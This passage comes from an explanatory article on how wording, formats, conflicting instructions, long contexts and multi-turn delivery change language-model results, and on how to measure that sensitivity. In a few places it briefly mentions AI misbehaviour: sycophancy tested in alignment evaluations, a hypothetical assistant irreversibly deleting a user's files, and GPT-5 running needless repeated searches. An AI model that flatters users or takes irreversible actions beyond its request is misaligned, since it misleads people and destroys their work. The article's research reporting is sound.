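Reasoning didn't protect GPT-5.4. On 100 questions from each of four tests, wrong keys lowered its average from 90.8% to 81.5% with reasoning off, and from 90.5% to 75.8% with high reasoning effort. Swaps lowered it by 5.0 and 8.7 points respectively. The researchers conclude that reasoning amplifies the damage, but the evidence for that is weaker, because the samples were small and reasoning halved the loss from wrong keys on questions about everyday physical tasks. Model size may help more than reasoning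 does. Wrong keys lowered Llama 3.3 70B's maths score from 95% to 90%, although swaps lowered it to 79%.

Automatically correcting typos can make a model's answers worse. When Llama 3.1 8B rewrote the text before answering yes-or-no questions about a passage, its accuracy fell from 73% to 13% because it changed content that the questions depended on. A spell-checker helped with typos from hitting the wrong key but not with swaps. If retyping a question without typos gets the right answer, the typos probably caused the error. Correcting the text by hand is safest, starting with the numbers.

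### Strict output formats

A strict format can leave no room for the reasoning steps a model needs. In one of Zhu and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o solved 42 of 100 maths problems when it answered directly and 90 when the prompt asked for reasoning. A form whose first field is "answer" can cause the same problem, because the model must answer before it has written any working. Kumar and Dobariya's prompts for letter-only answers probably lowered scores for this reason.

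A required format affects models less when they reason before replying, because they can work out the answer before the format applies. The problem can return when reasoning is off or very short. For GPT-5's lowest reasoning setting, OpenAI recommends having the model start its final answer with a brief explanation, and reports that this improves performance on harder tasks.

If a model solves a problem in free text but fails it in the required format, the format is the likely cause. A developer can put a field for reasoning steps before the answer field, or let the model answer freely and convert the reply to the required format in a second step. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* advises moving the description of the format out of the prompt and into Structured Outputs, a feature that automatically checks a reply's structure. OpenAI says this improves accuracy but gives no figures.

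### Too many instructions

Long lists of rules fail partly because each added rule is another chance for the model to make a mistake. If a model follows each of $n$ rules with probability $q$, and the rules are independent, it follows all of them with probability $q^n$. At 98% per rule, it follows all of 10 rules 82% of the time and all of 50 rules only 36% of the time.

The rate at which a model follows each rule can also fall as more rules are added. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz et al., 2025) tested 20 models by asking them to write a business report that included a list of required keywords. With 500 keywords, the best model included 68% of them, and models tended to follow instructions near the start of the list more often. Newer models may do better, but including a keyword is about the easiest instruction to follow, since it rarely affects how the model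 should carry out the others.

A prompt is probably overloading a model if the model breaks different rules on different runs but can follow any of them alone. OpenAI and Anthropic now recommend leaner prompts, and dividing the work can also help. OpenAI reports that GPT-5 performed best when separate tasks each had their own turn. For example, a model could write a report in one turn and check it against the house style in the next.

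### Instructions that conflict

Even two instructions can hurt a model's performance if they contradict each other. OpenAI's guide to GPT-5 warns that such contradictions can hurt GPT-5 more than other models. GPT-5 follows instructions closely, so it uses reasoning tokens trying to satisfy both, while another model might pick one at random.

The guide's example is a prompt for an assistant that schedules medical appointments and sorts patients by urgency, from red (within two hours) to green (within seven days). The prompt contains two contradictions.

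| Case | One rule | Another rule | OpenAI's correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent patient with no recorded consent | Never schedule without explicit consent in the chart | Assign the earliest same-day slot without contacting the patient | Assign the slot after informing the patient |
| Emergency | Look up the patient's profile before doing anything else | Tell the patient to call 911 immediately | Skip the lookup in an emergency |

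Each rule seems sensible by itself, and the rules conflict only for some patients. Someone who tested the prompt with a routine check-up would miss the problem.

The correction for emergencies works because it makes clear which rule takes priority. The correction for consent is less complete, because informing patients isn't the same as getting their consent. If the assistant tells an urgent patient about a slot and the patient hasn't agreed, one rule still requires the booking and the other still forbids it. The prompt also tells the assistant to hold a slot tentatively when it doesn't know whether the patient has consented. A clearer rule would extend this to every urgent patient, so that the assistant holds the earliest slot and books it only once the chart records consent.

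More reasoning doesn't necessarily help. *Using GPT-5.5* warns that higher effort can lead to overthinking, unnecessary searches and worse results when instructions conflict, when the prompt doesn't make clear when to stop, or when the model has open-ended access to tools. This makes sense, since the model can't work out whether the clinic cares more about speed or consent if the prompt doesn't settle it. OpenAI recommends raising the effort only when tests show a measurable gain. It says that fixing the contradictions made GPT-5's reasoning more efficient and improved its performance, but gives no scores for either guide's advice, so the size of the effect is unknown.

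An instruction can also interact badly with a model's existing habits. The company behind the code editor Cursor had a prompt that told models to be thorough and get the full picture before replying. It worked with older models, but GPT-5, which already gathered plenty of context, ran repeated searches on small tasks until the company softened the wording.

When two rules in a prompt conflict, the model often follows one on some runs and the other on the rest, or its reasoning gets longer without getting better. The tester can delete one of the suspected rules and rerun a case that triggers both. It also helps to read the whole prompt for contradictions, especially if several people have edited it. OpenAI says early users found contradictions in their own prompts this way.

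### Long contexts

A model can overlook a fact in a long context that it would use in a short one. In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 Turbo questions, each with 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer. The model got about 76% right when that document came first, 63% when it came last and 54% when it was in the middle, which was lower than the 56% the model got with no documents.

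One possible reason is that each attention head has a fixed total of attention to divide among all the tokens it can read. If a relevant token scores $d$ higher than each of $n$ others, its share is

$$\frac{e^d}{e^d+n}.$$

With $d = 7$, the share is 52% among 1,000 other tokens but only 1% among 100,000. Training can produce heads with larger differences in score, so this limit isn't fixed. The calculation also doesn't explain why the middle is worse than the ends.

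Newer models do much better on tests of finding a single fact, as *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier* reports, but keeping a whole document intact over a long session is harder. *LLMs Lose ~25% of Document Content During Long Editing Sessions* (2026) summarises a Microsoft Research test of 19 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. After 20 edits in a row, the average loss of content was about 25% for the best models and about 50% across all the models. Seventeen of the models preserved Python code almost perfectly, while recipes, fiction, sheet music and financial reports suffered most. The losses came mainly from rare but severe failures, so a series of good edits doesn't guarantee that the next one will be safe.

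If a model misses something in a long text, the user can send the relevant passage alone or move it next to the question. After a model edits a text, software that compares the two versions will show any missing text. OpenAI found that GPT-5 sometimes stopped following the system prompt's formatting instructions during long conversations, and that repeating them every three to five user messages fixed this.

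### Tasks spread over several turns

People often explain what they want over several messages. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects 15 models. They split each of 600 tasks from existing tests into pieces, and GPT-4o-mini simulated a user who revealed at most one piece per message. The tasks included writing code, database queries and summaries.

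In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. He gains 12 an hour, so he needs five hours. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready, and may mention the melting last. If the model has already answered "three hours" by then, it has to correct that answer.

Models scored 39% lower on average when they got a task in pieces over several messages than when they got it all at once. When they got all the pieces as a list in one message, they kept 95.1% of their original performance, so the new wording caused little of the loss.

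The researchers ran each conversation ten times to separate ability from reliability. If $S$ is the set of scores for one task, they defined

$$A = \text{percentile}_{90}(S), \qquad U = \text{percentile}_{90}(S) - \text{percentile}_{10}(S).$$

$A$, or aptitude, is the score on a good run, and $U$, or unreliability, is the gap between good and bad runs. Spreading out the task lowered GPT-4.1's good-run score from 82 to 71 and its bad-run score from 68 to 24. Across all the models, it mainly hurt reliability, with aptitude falling by 16% and unreliability rising by 112%.

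Laban and colleagues trace the problem largely to models answering too early. The models fill in missing details with assumptions, then rely too heavily on their own earlier attempts. The reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others, perhaps because their longer replies contained more assumptions. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, blame a mismatch between what the user intends and what the model understands. The two explanations overlap, since an early answer depends on a guess about what the user wants.

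Translation was an exception. Two GPT-4o models did about as well when each message added two sentences to translate as when they got the whole document at once, because new sentences didn't make the earlier translations wrong. This also explains why giving each separate task its own turn can help, even though spreading one task over several turns hurts performance.

GPT-4o scored 90.9% with all the pieces of the task in one message and 59.1% with the pieces spread over several messages. Repeating all the earlier pieces in every message raised the lower score to 65.3%, and repeating everything once at the end raised it to 76.6%. That final message contained everything the model needed, but the earlier wrong attempts were still in the context. It solved about 43% of the failed conversations. Judging by the scores, a single message in a new conversation would have solved at least 78% of them.

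Minimizing the randomness of the replies still left a gap of about 30 points between good and bad runs. The 2026 version of *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* reports that warning the model that the user might reveal the task gradually improved scores by only about 1%. When a conversation goes wrong, users usually get better results by asking the model to list all the requirements so far, checking the list, and pasting it into a new conversation.

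Newer models lose less accuracy when a task is spread over several messages, but the improvement is mostly in programming. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports a retest by Laban's team in which the average loss fell from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python tasks. Chen and colleagues found a similar contrast. The table shows accuracy in per cent with the task in one message and then spread over several.

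| Model | Code | Maths | Databases | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96 → 93 | 95 → 77 | 94 → 43 | 87 → 41 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99 → 99 | 97 → 73 | 99 → 42 | 98 → 38 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 98 → 95 | 98 → 56 | 93 → 36 | 94 → 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 97 → 88 | 95 → 65 | 94 → 42 | 95 → 51 |

The database results look suspicious because five of the eight models tested, from four different companies, got either 45 or 46 of the 107 tasks right. This suggests that something about the test itself may have held them back. Chen and colleagues also scored only the last answer, while Laban and colleagues gave credit for the best one. Each model had only one conversation per task, so the results can't show how much of the remaining loss comes from lower reliability.

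Even the good results for code can be fragile. When the simulated user asked two questions about the required function name, without changing anything, Gemini 3.7 Flash fell from 99% to 68% and Claude Sonnet 5 from 88% to 58%, while GPT-5.6 Luna stayed at 92%. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) also found that GPT-5.5 and three other models did steadily worse on maths problems as the user revealed, revised or switched more of the request.

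Training can recover much of the loss. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), Chen, Wu and Leskovec trained models to answer at the end of a conversation as they would have answered a single complete message. This raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 44.7% to 71.7% on tasks spread over several turns. The training used only the model's own single-message behaviour as a guide to the right answers, which is good evidence that the model already had the ability. In *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2026), training also rewarded models for holding back when they didn't yet have enough information, which reduced premature answers and raised scores from 62.6% to 75.1%.

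## Measuring how far results depend on wording

Prompt sensitivity is how much a model's output changes when the prompt's wording changes but its meaning doesn't. Liu and Chu linked it to differences in hidden states. A tester can measure how much a model's average score depends on the wording, or how likely a single answer is to change. A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other, so a good test reports both.

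### Writing and checking the paraphrases

Before seeing any results, the tester writes several versions of the prompt in words that real users might choose. All the versions should ask for the same form of answer, or the test will also measure the effect of changing the format. A dozen versions may be enough for average scores. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, found that 12 templates gave much the same results as more than 100 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.

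Someone then has to check that the versions mean the same thing. "√x is greater than 0" and "√x is at least 0" look almost identical, but the first is false when x is 0. In *FormInv*, Thomas and Thomas (2026) used GPT-4o to reword true mathematical statements. Of the 15 rewordings they audited that replaced connectives such as "if and only if", 7 were wrong. They also found four faulty rewordings in MathCheck, a published test. When they removed those four, GPT-4o fell from second place to fourth.

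One way to find faulty rewordings with little effort is to run several models on both the original and the reworded version. If most models get the original right and the rewording wrong, the rewording is probably faulty. But a weakness that most of the models share would produce the same pattern, so a person still needs to read the suspicious cases. It also helps to read a sample of the other cases, since some faulty rewordings may not affect enough models to show up.

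Checks should cover the instructions as well as the questions. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) report in *JudgeSense* that they had to withdraw an earlier version of their test because one of its templates reversed the meaning of the answers. A model that understood both templates perfectly therefore appeared to contradict itself.

### Repeating the original prompt

Some answers would have changed even with the same wording, because models usually choose tokens partly at random. The tester can estimate how many by running each wording twice and counting how often the two answers differ.

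Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability $p$ under one wording and $q$ under another. Two runs with different wordings give different verdicts, one right and one wrong, with probability $p(1-q)+q(1-p)$. Two runs with the same wording do so with probability $2p(1-p)$ or $2q(1-q)$, depending on the wording. Subtracting the average of these two from the disagreement between wordings gives

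$$p(1-q)+q(1-p)-\big[p(1-p)+q(1-q)\big]=(p-q)^2.$$

If the chance of a right answer is $p = 0.9$ with one wording and $q = 0.6$ with another, the two wordings give different verdicts 42% of the time, while two runs of the same wording differ 33% of the time on average. The difference is only 9 percentage points, although the chance of a right answer fell by 30. If a model always gives the same answer to the same wording, $p$ and $q$ can only be 0 or 1, and there is no disagreement between repeated runs to subtract. A model that answers erratically can therefore seem less sensitive to wording than it is, so Bellibatlu and colleagues don't interpret a result when the model's repeated answers agree less than 90% of the time. If the budget allows, running each wording many times and comparing $p$ with $q$ directly avoids the problem.

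Testers who want to know whether a particular change matters, such as making a patient sound uncertain when asking for medical advice, also need to compare its effect with that of ordinary paraphrases. *Compared to What?* (2026) reports that some changes of this kind had larger effects than repeating the prompt did, but effects no different from those of paraphrases. In such cases, the model may be reacting to the new wording in general rather than to the patient's uncertainty.

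### Two wordings and 500 questions

The tester then scores the answers by meaning, so that "B", "(B)" and "The answer is B" all count as the same answer. Suppose a model answers 500 questions under two wordings, with these invented results:

| | Right with wording B | Wrong with wording B |
|---|---|---|
| Right with wording A | 340 | 60 |
| Wrong with wording A | 60 | 40 |

The model gets 400 of the 500 questions right with each wording, so its accuracy is 80% both times. But 60 answers went from wrong to right and 60 went from right to wrong, so 24% of the answers switched. When both scores are 80%, that share could be anywhere from zero, if the model misses the same 100 questions both times, to 40%, if it misses 100 entirely different questions the second time.

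Suppose the tester also repeats each wording, and 6% of the verdicts change between runs of wording A and 10% between runs of wording B. Repetition then accounts for about 8 of the 24 percentage points, and the other 16 are due to the wording.

A standard significance test can miss this completely. Thomas and Thomas suggest McNemar's test for comparing two wordings. If $b$ answers became wrong and $c$ became right, its statistic is

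$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}.$$

Here $b$ and $c$ are both 60, so the statistic is zero. The test can show that one wording is more accurate than another, but not that answers are stable.

With more than two wordings, the tester can report the standard deviation of the average scores across wordings, the best and worst scores, and how often two wordings give different verdicts on the same question. People also report the share of questions with the same verdict under every wording, but this share falls as more wordings are added. The best score helps to estimate the elicitation gap, while the average and worst scores are better indicators of what users will get.

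### Early findings

Concern about wording grew out of work on few-shot prompts, as *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) recounts. In 2021, Zhao and colleagues found that models favoured labels that appeared often in the examples, labels near the end of the prompt, and words that were common in general. They measured the bias by giving the model an input with no content, such as "N/A", and then adjusted the model's probabilities to remove the bias. A year later, Lu and colleagues studied the order of the examples. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the order often mattered more than the number of examples.

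Later work found similar effects from details a human reader would barely notice. Sclar and colleagues (2023) changed only formatting, such as separators, capital letters and spacing, and found differences of up to 76 percentage points in accuracy. Mizrahi and colleagues (2024) tested 20 models on 39 tasks and found that paraphrasing the prompt could change which model scored highest.

The 76-point gap is the largest that Sclar and colleagues found, so we can infer little from it about the effect of a typical format change. These studies also tested models that are now several generations old. More importantly, other researchers have questioned whether the answers themselves changed that much.

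### How much of the sensitivity comes from scoring

Hua and colleagues argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from rigid scoring. They tested seven models on six sets of questions, using 12 templates for each. Then they compared the usual scoring methods with a judge, a second language model that reads the question, the correct answer and the reply, and decides whether the reply is right.

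The usual method for multiple-choice questions was log-likelihood scoring, in which the program takes the option the model gives the highest probability as its answer, without reading a reply. This is unreliable when a template invites a full sentence instead of a letter. A correct option in unusual words may also get a lower probability than a wrong one in common words. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) proposes writing several paraphrases of each option and scoring the option by its most probable paraphrase. This narrowed the gap between English and Spanish scores for four large open-weight models.

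The effect of the judge was large. With log-likelihood scoring, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.005. (Hua and colleagues also give a range of 0.17 for the judge's scores, but this must be a mistake, because 12 scores with that standard deviation can't be more than about 0.025 apart.)

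The ranking of models also became more stable. The table shows the average correlation between two templates' rankings of the same four open-weight models. A correlation of 1 means that the order was always the same.

| Test | Log-likelihood scoring | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 0.15 | 0.50 |

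The judge helped on all three, but a correlation of 0.50 on graduate-level science still leaves a lot of disagreement about which model is best. On a set of mathematics problems, the usual scoring program already recognised equivalent expressions, and both methods gave correlations of about 0.96. A good scoring program can therefore work as well as a judge when the answers have a clear form.

When Hua and colleagues used better scoring, most of the variation in Gemma-2's average disappeared, but many individual answers still depended on the template. This supports a narrower conclusion than theirs, which is that sensitivity to wording may be more a product of evaluation than a flaw in the models. In their human check, people marked the answers to 50 questions from each of the six tests, under all 12 templates, and only 73% of the questions got the same verdict under every template. The figure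 was 88% for SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and 52% for GPQA Diamond. The models always chose the most probable token, which removes most of the randomness, so wording must have caused most of the changes in verdict.

### Stable averages and unstable answers

Sadrieh measured how much of the variation a comparison of averages would miss. The measure is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{\text{best template's average score} - \text{worst template's average score}}{\text{average, over all examples, of each example's best score} - \text{its worst}}.$$

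If the same template is best on every example and the same one is worst, $\rho$ is zero. In the 500-question example, the two averages are equal, so the numerator is zero and $\rho$ is 100%. Sadrieh found an average $\rho$ of 54% across four models and 11 tests. More than half of the typical gap between an example's best and worst scores therefore came from the combination of template and example, and would not show up in a comparison of averages. This also limits how much a search for the best template can help, because the best one differs from example to example.

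The 54% is a share of gaps between best and worst scores, and doesn't show how large those gaps were. It ranged from about 15% on HellaSwag, where a few templates did badly on almost everything, to over 70% on two other tests. The models were small, with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, and in the Qwen family the share fell from 66% in the smaller model to 41% in the larger one. Sadrieh scored replies by how much their wording overlapped with a reference answer, so the objection Hua and colleagues raise could also apply here. But the samples of output that Sadrieh read were in the expected form, so the scoring method probably doesn't explain most of the result.

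Average accuracy can stay stable because changes in opposite directions cancel out. If 120 of 500 answers change between two wordings, and each change is equally likely to be from wrong to right or from right to wrong, the two accuracies will typically differ by about $\sqrt{120}/500$, or 2.2 percentage points. With 5,000 questions and the same 24% of answers changing, the typical difference is only 0.7 points. A larger test therefore makes the averages look steadier without making individual answers more dependable.

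This can explain the tiny variation in Gemma-2's averages. Its accuracy on ARC-Challenge was about 90%, and the agreement between templates in the human check implies that any two of them led to different verdicts on roughly 4% of the questions. If those differences cancelled at random, the standard deviation would be about 0.004 on a test of about 1,200 questions, roughly the size of ARC-Challenge. Hua and colleagues observed 0.005. Their results are therefore a good reason to trust a judge-scored average from one sensible template, at least on tests like this one, but not to expect the same answer to a single difficult question after rewording it.

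### Tests on newer models and other tasks

Models can differ widely in how often rewording a question changes their answers. Thomas and Thomas compared models on 43 theorems that every model got right in the original wording, each with about six rewordings. DeepSeek V3 changed its answer on at least one rewording for 4.7% of the theorems, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did so for 41.9%. Using only theorems that every model got right keeps a weak model from looking inconsistent just because it makes more mistakes. But every theorem statement in the test is true, so a model that tends to say "true" will look stable whether or not it understands the statements.

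Moral questions have no answer key, so testers can measure only whether the verdict changes. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, Berkeley, 2026) tested GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B on 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were at fault in a dispute. The bottom three rows of the table come from a sample of 100 dilemmas.

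| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Small edits, such as removing a sentence or changing the weather | 7.5% |
| Added cues, such as friends taking the narrator's side | 10.8% |
| Different point of view | 24.3% |
| Explanation before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Instructions moved to the system prompt | 22.5% |
| No instructions, only the dilemma | 55.0% |

The last figure is the least certain because, with no instructions, the models wrote free-form advice that another model had to sort into verdicts. Two people who did the same sorting agreed only 66% of the time. The rewrites from a different point of view also removed the forum's vocabulary, which may have changed how the models understood the question.

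The small edits seem to have had some effect, though a much smaller one than the change in point of view. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat the edits as harmless because the 7.5% falls within the range of 4 to 13% that they found when they repeated the original dilemmas. But they measured the two differently. For the repeats, they counted a dilemma as unstable if any of three runs gave a different verdict, which happened for 8.3% on average. For the edits, they compared a single run with the majority of those three. The same comparison with an unedited dilemma would probably have shown a different verdict only about 3 to 6% of the time.

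Newer models did better on a much smaller test. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on ten moral questions, each worded two ways. Each model gave the same verdict on both wordings for nine or ten of the questions, both with and without reasoning. This is encouraging, but a model that changes its verdict on a quarter of such reworded questions could still be consistent on all ten.

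Repeating a prompt can't show whether the results depend on its wording. In *When Stability Fails*, Riasat (2026) asked GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 to choose 20 genes from a table of statistics. Each model gave almost identical lists across ten runs of the same prompt. Between two wordings of the prompt, the overlap was 0.74 for GPT-5.2, 0.08 for Gemini and 1.00 for Claude, on a scale where 1 means identical lists. If every list had 20 genes, the lists from the two wordings shared about 17, 3 and 20 genes, respectively.

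But one wording emphasised statistical significance and the other emphasised the size of the effect. These are different reasons to be interested in a gene, so Gemini may have been right to choose different genes. Claude's perfect consistency doesn't show that its choices were good. In another ranking task in the same study, it named 20 genes per run that weren't in the table.

Researchers have also tried rewording alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as people want it to. A five-day project in July 2026 tried 26 variations of prompts on 14 models in tests of honesty, attempts to persuade, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Most effects differed from model to model and test to test, and more capable models weren't clearly less sensitive to wording. In the sycophancy test, the variations changed almost every model's score more than rerunning the original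 prompts did. But the project used only two or three original prompts per test, and some variations, such as presenting a situation as hypothetical, arguably changed the meaning. The results are a reason to test several wordings before calling a model honest or sycophantic, but the project was too small to show how much wording usually matters.

### How sensitive the judges are

Using a model as a judge makes scores less dependent on the format of a reply, but the wording of the judge's own prompt could also affect the scores. Hua and colleagues repeated part of their analysis with a different model as judge and got nearly the same results, but they did not report rewording the judge's instructions.

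Bellibatlu and colleagues tested this with 25 judges and 880 items. Each judge saw each item with two wordings of the instructions, and again with the wording unchanged. The table shows how much lower agreement was between wordings than between repetitions.

| Task | Agreement lost to rewording (points) |
|---|---|
| Rate a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 | 18.1 |
| Decide whether a statement is correct | 5.7 |
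| Choose the better of two responses | 4.5 |
| Choose the more relevant of two passages | 3.4 |

The researchers had decided that a loss below 2 points wouldn't matter in practice. Models from the same company tend to behave alike, and once the researchers allowed for this, only the losses for coherence and correctness were clearly above 2 points. Much of the difference between tasks comes from the rating scale. Most of the changed ratings had moved by only one step, and when the researchers merged the five ratings into "high" and "low", the loss on coherence fell from 18.1 points to 7.4.

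The results also show how an erratic judge can seem stable. On coherence, Llama 3 8B's ratings always matched when the wording stayed the same, and matched 67% of the time when it changed, a loss of 33 points. DeepSeek V4 Flash lost only 5 points, but its ratings matched just 67% of the time under the same wording and 62% under different wordings. Someone who looked only at the loss would choose DeepSeek, although its ratings changed slightly more often than Llama's when the wording changed.

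These findings don't overturn Hua and colleagues' main result. Their judge was given the correct answer and only had to decide whether the reply matched it, which is easier than rating coherence and probably less sensitive to wording. The study of judges also included no OpenAI models, and nobody independently checked that its pairs of instructions meant the same thing.

It isn't clear which features make a judge's prompt more reliable. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), judges agreed with each other more when the prompt demanded a strict output format, but controlling for other features of the prompts cut the link by more than half, and it was no longer statistically significant. A tester can give the judge the correct answer where one exists, ask it to choose between two options instead of giving a rating, and rerun a sample of items with a second wording of the prompt.

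### Making models less sensitive

More specific prompts may make results depend less on wording. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* describes a program that adds technical terms and explicit directions to a request, such as asking the model to "validate function parameters" rather than "check the inputs". The program reduced the spread of scores on coding tasks by 40.7%. The paper also reports that instructions with higher average scores had a smaller spread across 11 versions, and calls this a scaling law. Part of that pattern is arithmetic, because one bad reply both lowers the average and widens the spread. Some versions also added vagueness or irrelevant information, so they weren't true paraphrases.

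Developers can also train a model on several wordings of each task. Sadrieh compared ways of doing this and found that simply mixing the wordings gave the highest accuracy in three of four models, but didn't reliably make individual answers more stable. One reason may be that different wordings change the model's weights in conflicting ways. In a 1-billion-weight Llama model, 57% of the weights got opposing updates from at least two wordings, and averaging the updates shrank them by about a fifth.

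Sadrieh's solution is to decide by a weighted vote whether each weight should go up or down, and then average only the updates that agree. This roughly halved the variation on individual examples in the two smallest models. It had no such advantage in the two 8-billion-weight models, which Sadrieh trained by adjusting only a small set of added weights. More consistent answers aren't necessarily more accurate. On one of the examples Sadrieh inspected, the model trained with the vote gave the same wrong answer under every template.

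## When a request is ambiguous

Laban and colleagues found that models tend to answer too early when they receive a task in pieces. Many requests that arrive complete also have more than one reasonable reading or leave out something the answer depends on. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*. Sterling Holloway voiced it in the 1967 film, and Scarlett Johansson did in the 2016 one. A model can pick a film without saying so, name the film it has assumed, answer for both, or ask which one the user means.

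### When a question is worth asking

Asking takes the user's time, and guessing wrong can cost more. Let $p$ be the chance that the model's best guess at the meaning is wrong, $L$ the cost of acting on a wrong guess, and $c$ the cost of asking. If the user's reply would settle the matter, the model should ask rather than guess when

$$pL > c.$$

Suppose there is a 40% chance that the model picks the wrong *Jungle Book* film (the numbers in this example and the next are invented). Some users will notice and ask again, while others will leave with the wrong name, and the average loss from a wrong pick is 30 seconds. A clarifying question takes 15 seconds. Guessing has an expected loss of 0.4 × 30, or 12 seconds, so it is slightly better than asking.

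The Model Spec, in which OpenAI (2025) describes how its models should behave, gives a more dangerous example, in which a user tells an assistant to clean up their desktop and it deletes all the files. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the user only wanted the files sorted into folders, and that replacing them would take five hours. Deleting the files would then lose the user an expected 30 minutes, while asking first would take one minute.

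| Response | Expected cost: snake's voice | Expected cost: deleting the files |
|---|---|---|
| Guess silently | 12 seconds | 30 minutes |
| State the assumption | 9 seconds | 30 minutes |
| Cover both readings | 3 seconds | Not possible |
| Ask | 15 seconds | 1 minute |

Naming the assumed film lets every user spot a wrong guess. If a correction takes 20 seconds and the extra words take one second to read, the expected delay is 9 seconds. Naming both actors is better still. But telling the user about an assumption can't restore files that the model has already permanently deleted.

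The model should ask about the desktop unless it is more than 99.7% sure, since the break-even value of $p$ is $c/L$, or 1 in 300. It could also move the files to the recycle bin without emptying it. A wrong guess might then take two minutes to undo, so the expected loss would be only 12 seconds. Acting on a guess can therefore be better than asking when the action is reversible, even if an irreversible action would be reckless.

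How much a question delays the work depends on whether anyone is there to reply. If the user has gone to bed, the model can leave the question for the morning and do everything that doesn't depend on the answer, since stopping to wait could waste the whole night. It can also make a wrong guess less likely by looking for clues first. Someone who asks when a television series starts probably wants the date for their own country, and the software may already have their location.

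### Ambiguous questions of fact

In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested whether models notice ambiguity and whether they then ask about it. They drew 1,000 questions at random from AmbigQA, a dataset that Min and colleagues built in 2020 from Natural Questions. Human annotators had marked 575 of them as ambiguous and 425 as clear. The dataset also includes more specific rewrites of each ambiguous question, about 4.3 on average.

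Ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Qwen family answered the questions, then judged in a separate test whether each question was ambiguous. The researchers ran both tests with and without relevant passages from Wikipedia. GPT-5 nano recorded whether each response included an answer, a refusal or a clarifying question. The table shows the results without the passages, in per cent.

| Model | Ambiguous questions it called ambiguous | Clear questions it called ambiguous | Ambiguous questions on which it asked for clarification |
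|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.3 | 61.9 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5 | 51.8 | 0.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 69.7 | 68.2 | 1.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7 | 61.6 | 4.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.0 | 63.3 | 0.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65.2 | 60.5 | 0.2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 61.2 | 41.4 | 0.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.3 | 49.2 | 0.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8 | 30.4 | 2.3 |
| GPT-4 | 15.0 | 5.9 | 0.5 |

The models answered between 81% and 93% of the ambiguous questions without asking a clarifying question or refusing. Su and Cardie conclude that models often detect that a question is ambiguous but don't show it unless someone asks.

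The figures support the second half of that conclusion better than the first. Most of the models also called many clear questions ambiguous. Qwen2.5 14B applied that label to clear questions almost as often as to ambiguous ones, so its judgments were nearly useless for telling the two apart. Claude 3.5 Sonnet separated them best, but the gap between its two rates was only 24 percentage points. GPT-4o also judged about 65% of the rewrites ambiguous, although they were meant to remove the ambiguity. Some of the supposedly clear questions may have a second reading that the annotators missed, which would make the models look worse than they are.

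The Wikipedia passages made clarifying questions even rarer, although they made most models better at telling which questions were ambiguous. Claude 3.5 Haiku's rate of asking on ambiguous questions fell from 4.9% to 2.4%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 2.3% to 0.3%. Su and Cardie suggest that models treat a passage as a sign that the question has an answer. Several models did become more likely to call any question clear when given the passages. But in nine of the ten, the gap between how often they flagged ambiguous questions and how often they flagged clear ones grew.

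It isn't obvious that the models should have asked for clarification more often. The researchers had told them to answer the questions, and a wrong guess about trivia does little harm. Some good replies were also counted as plain answers. If a model wrote that Sterling Holloway voiced the snake in the 1967 film, or named both actors, GPT-5 nano would have put the reply in the same category as a silent guess, so low rates of asking don't show how many users were misled.

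The models in the study are also old, all dating from 2025 or earlier. The main text names Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Haiku, but one supplementary table lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5.

### What only the user knows and what the model doesn't know

Asking which film the user means doesn't help if the model doesn't know the cast of either. Tang and colleagues try to separate what the user must clarify from what the model doesn't know. For a question $x$, $\mathcal{W}(x)$ is the set of correct answers across all its readings, and $\mathcal{M}(x)$ is the set of those answers that a particular model can give. In the snake example, $\mathcal{W}(x)$ contains Holloway and Johansson, but a model that knows only the newer film has only Johansson in $\mathcal{M}(x)$.

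Their method, CircleClar, estimates $\mathcal{M}(x)$ from the model's replies alone:

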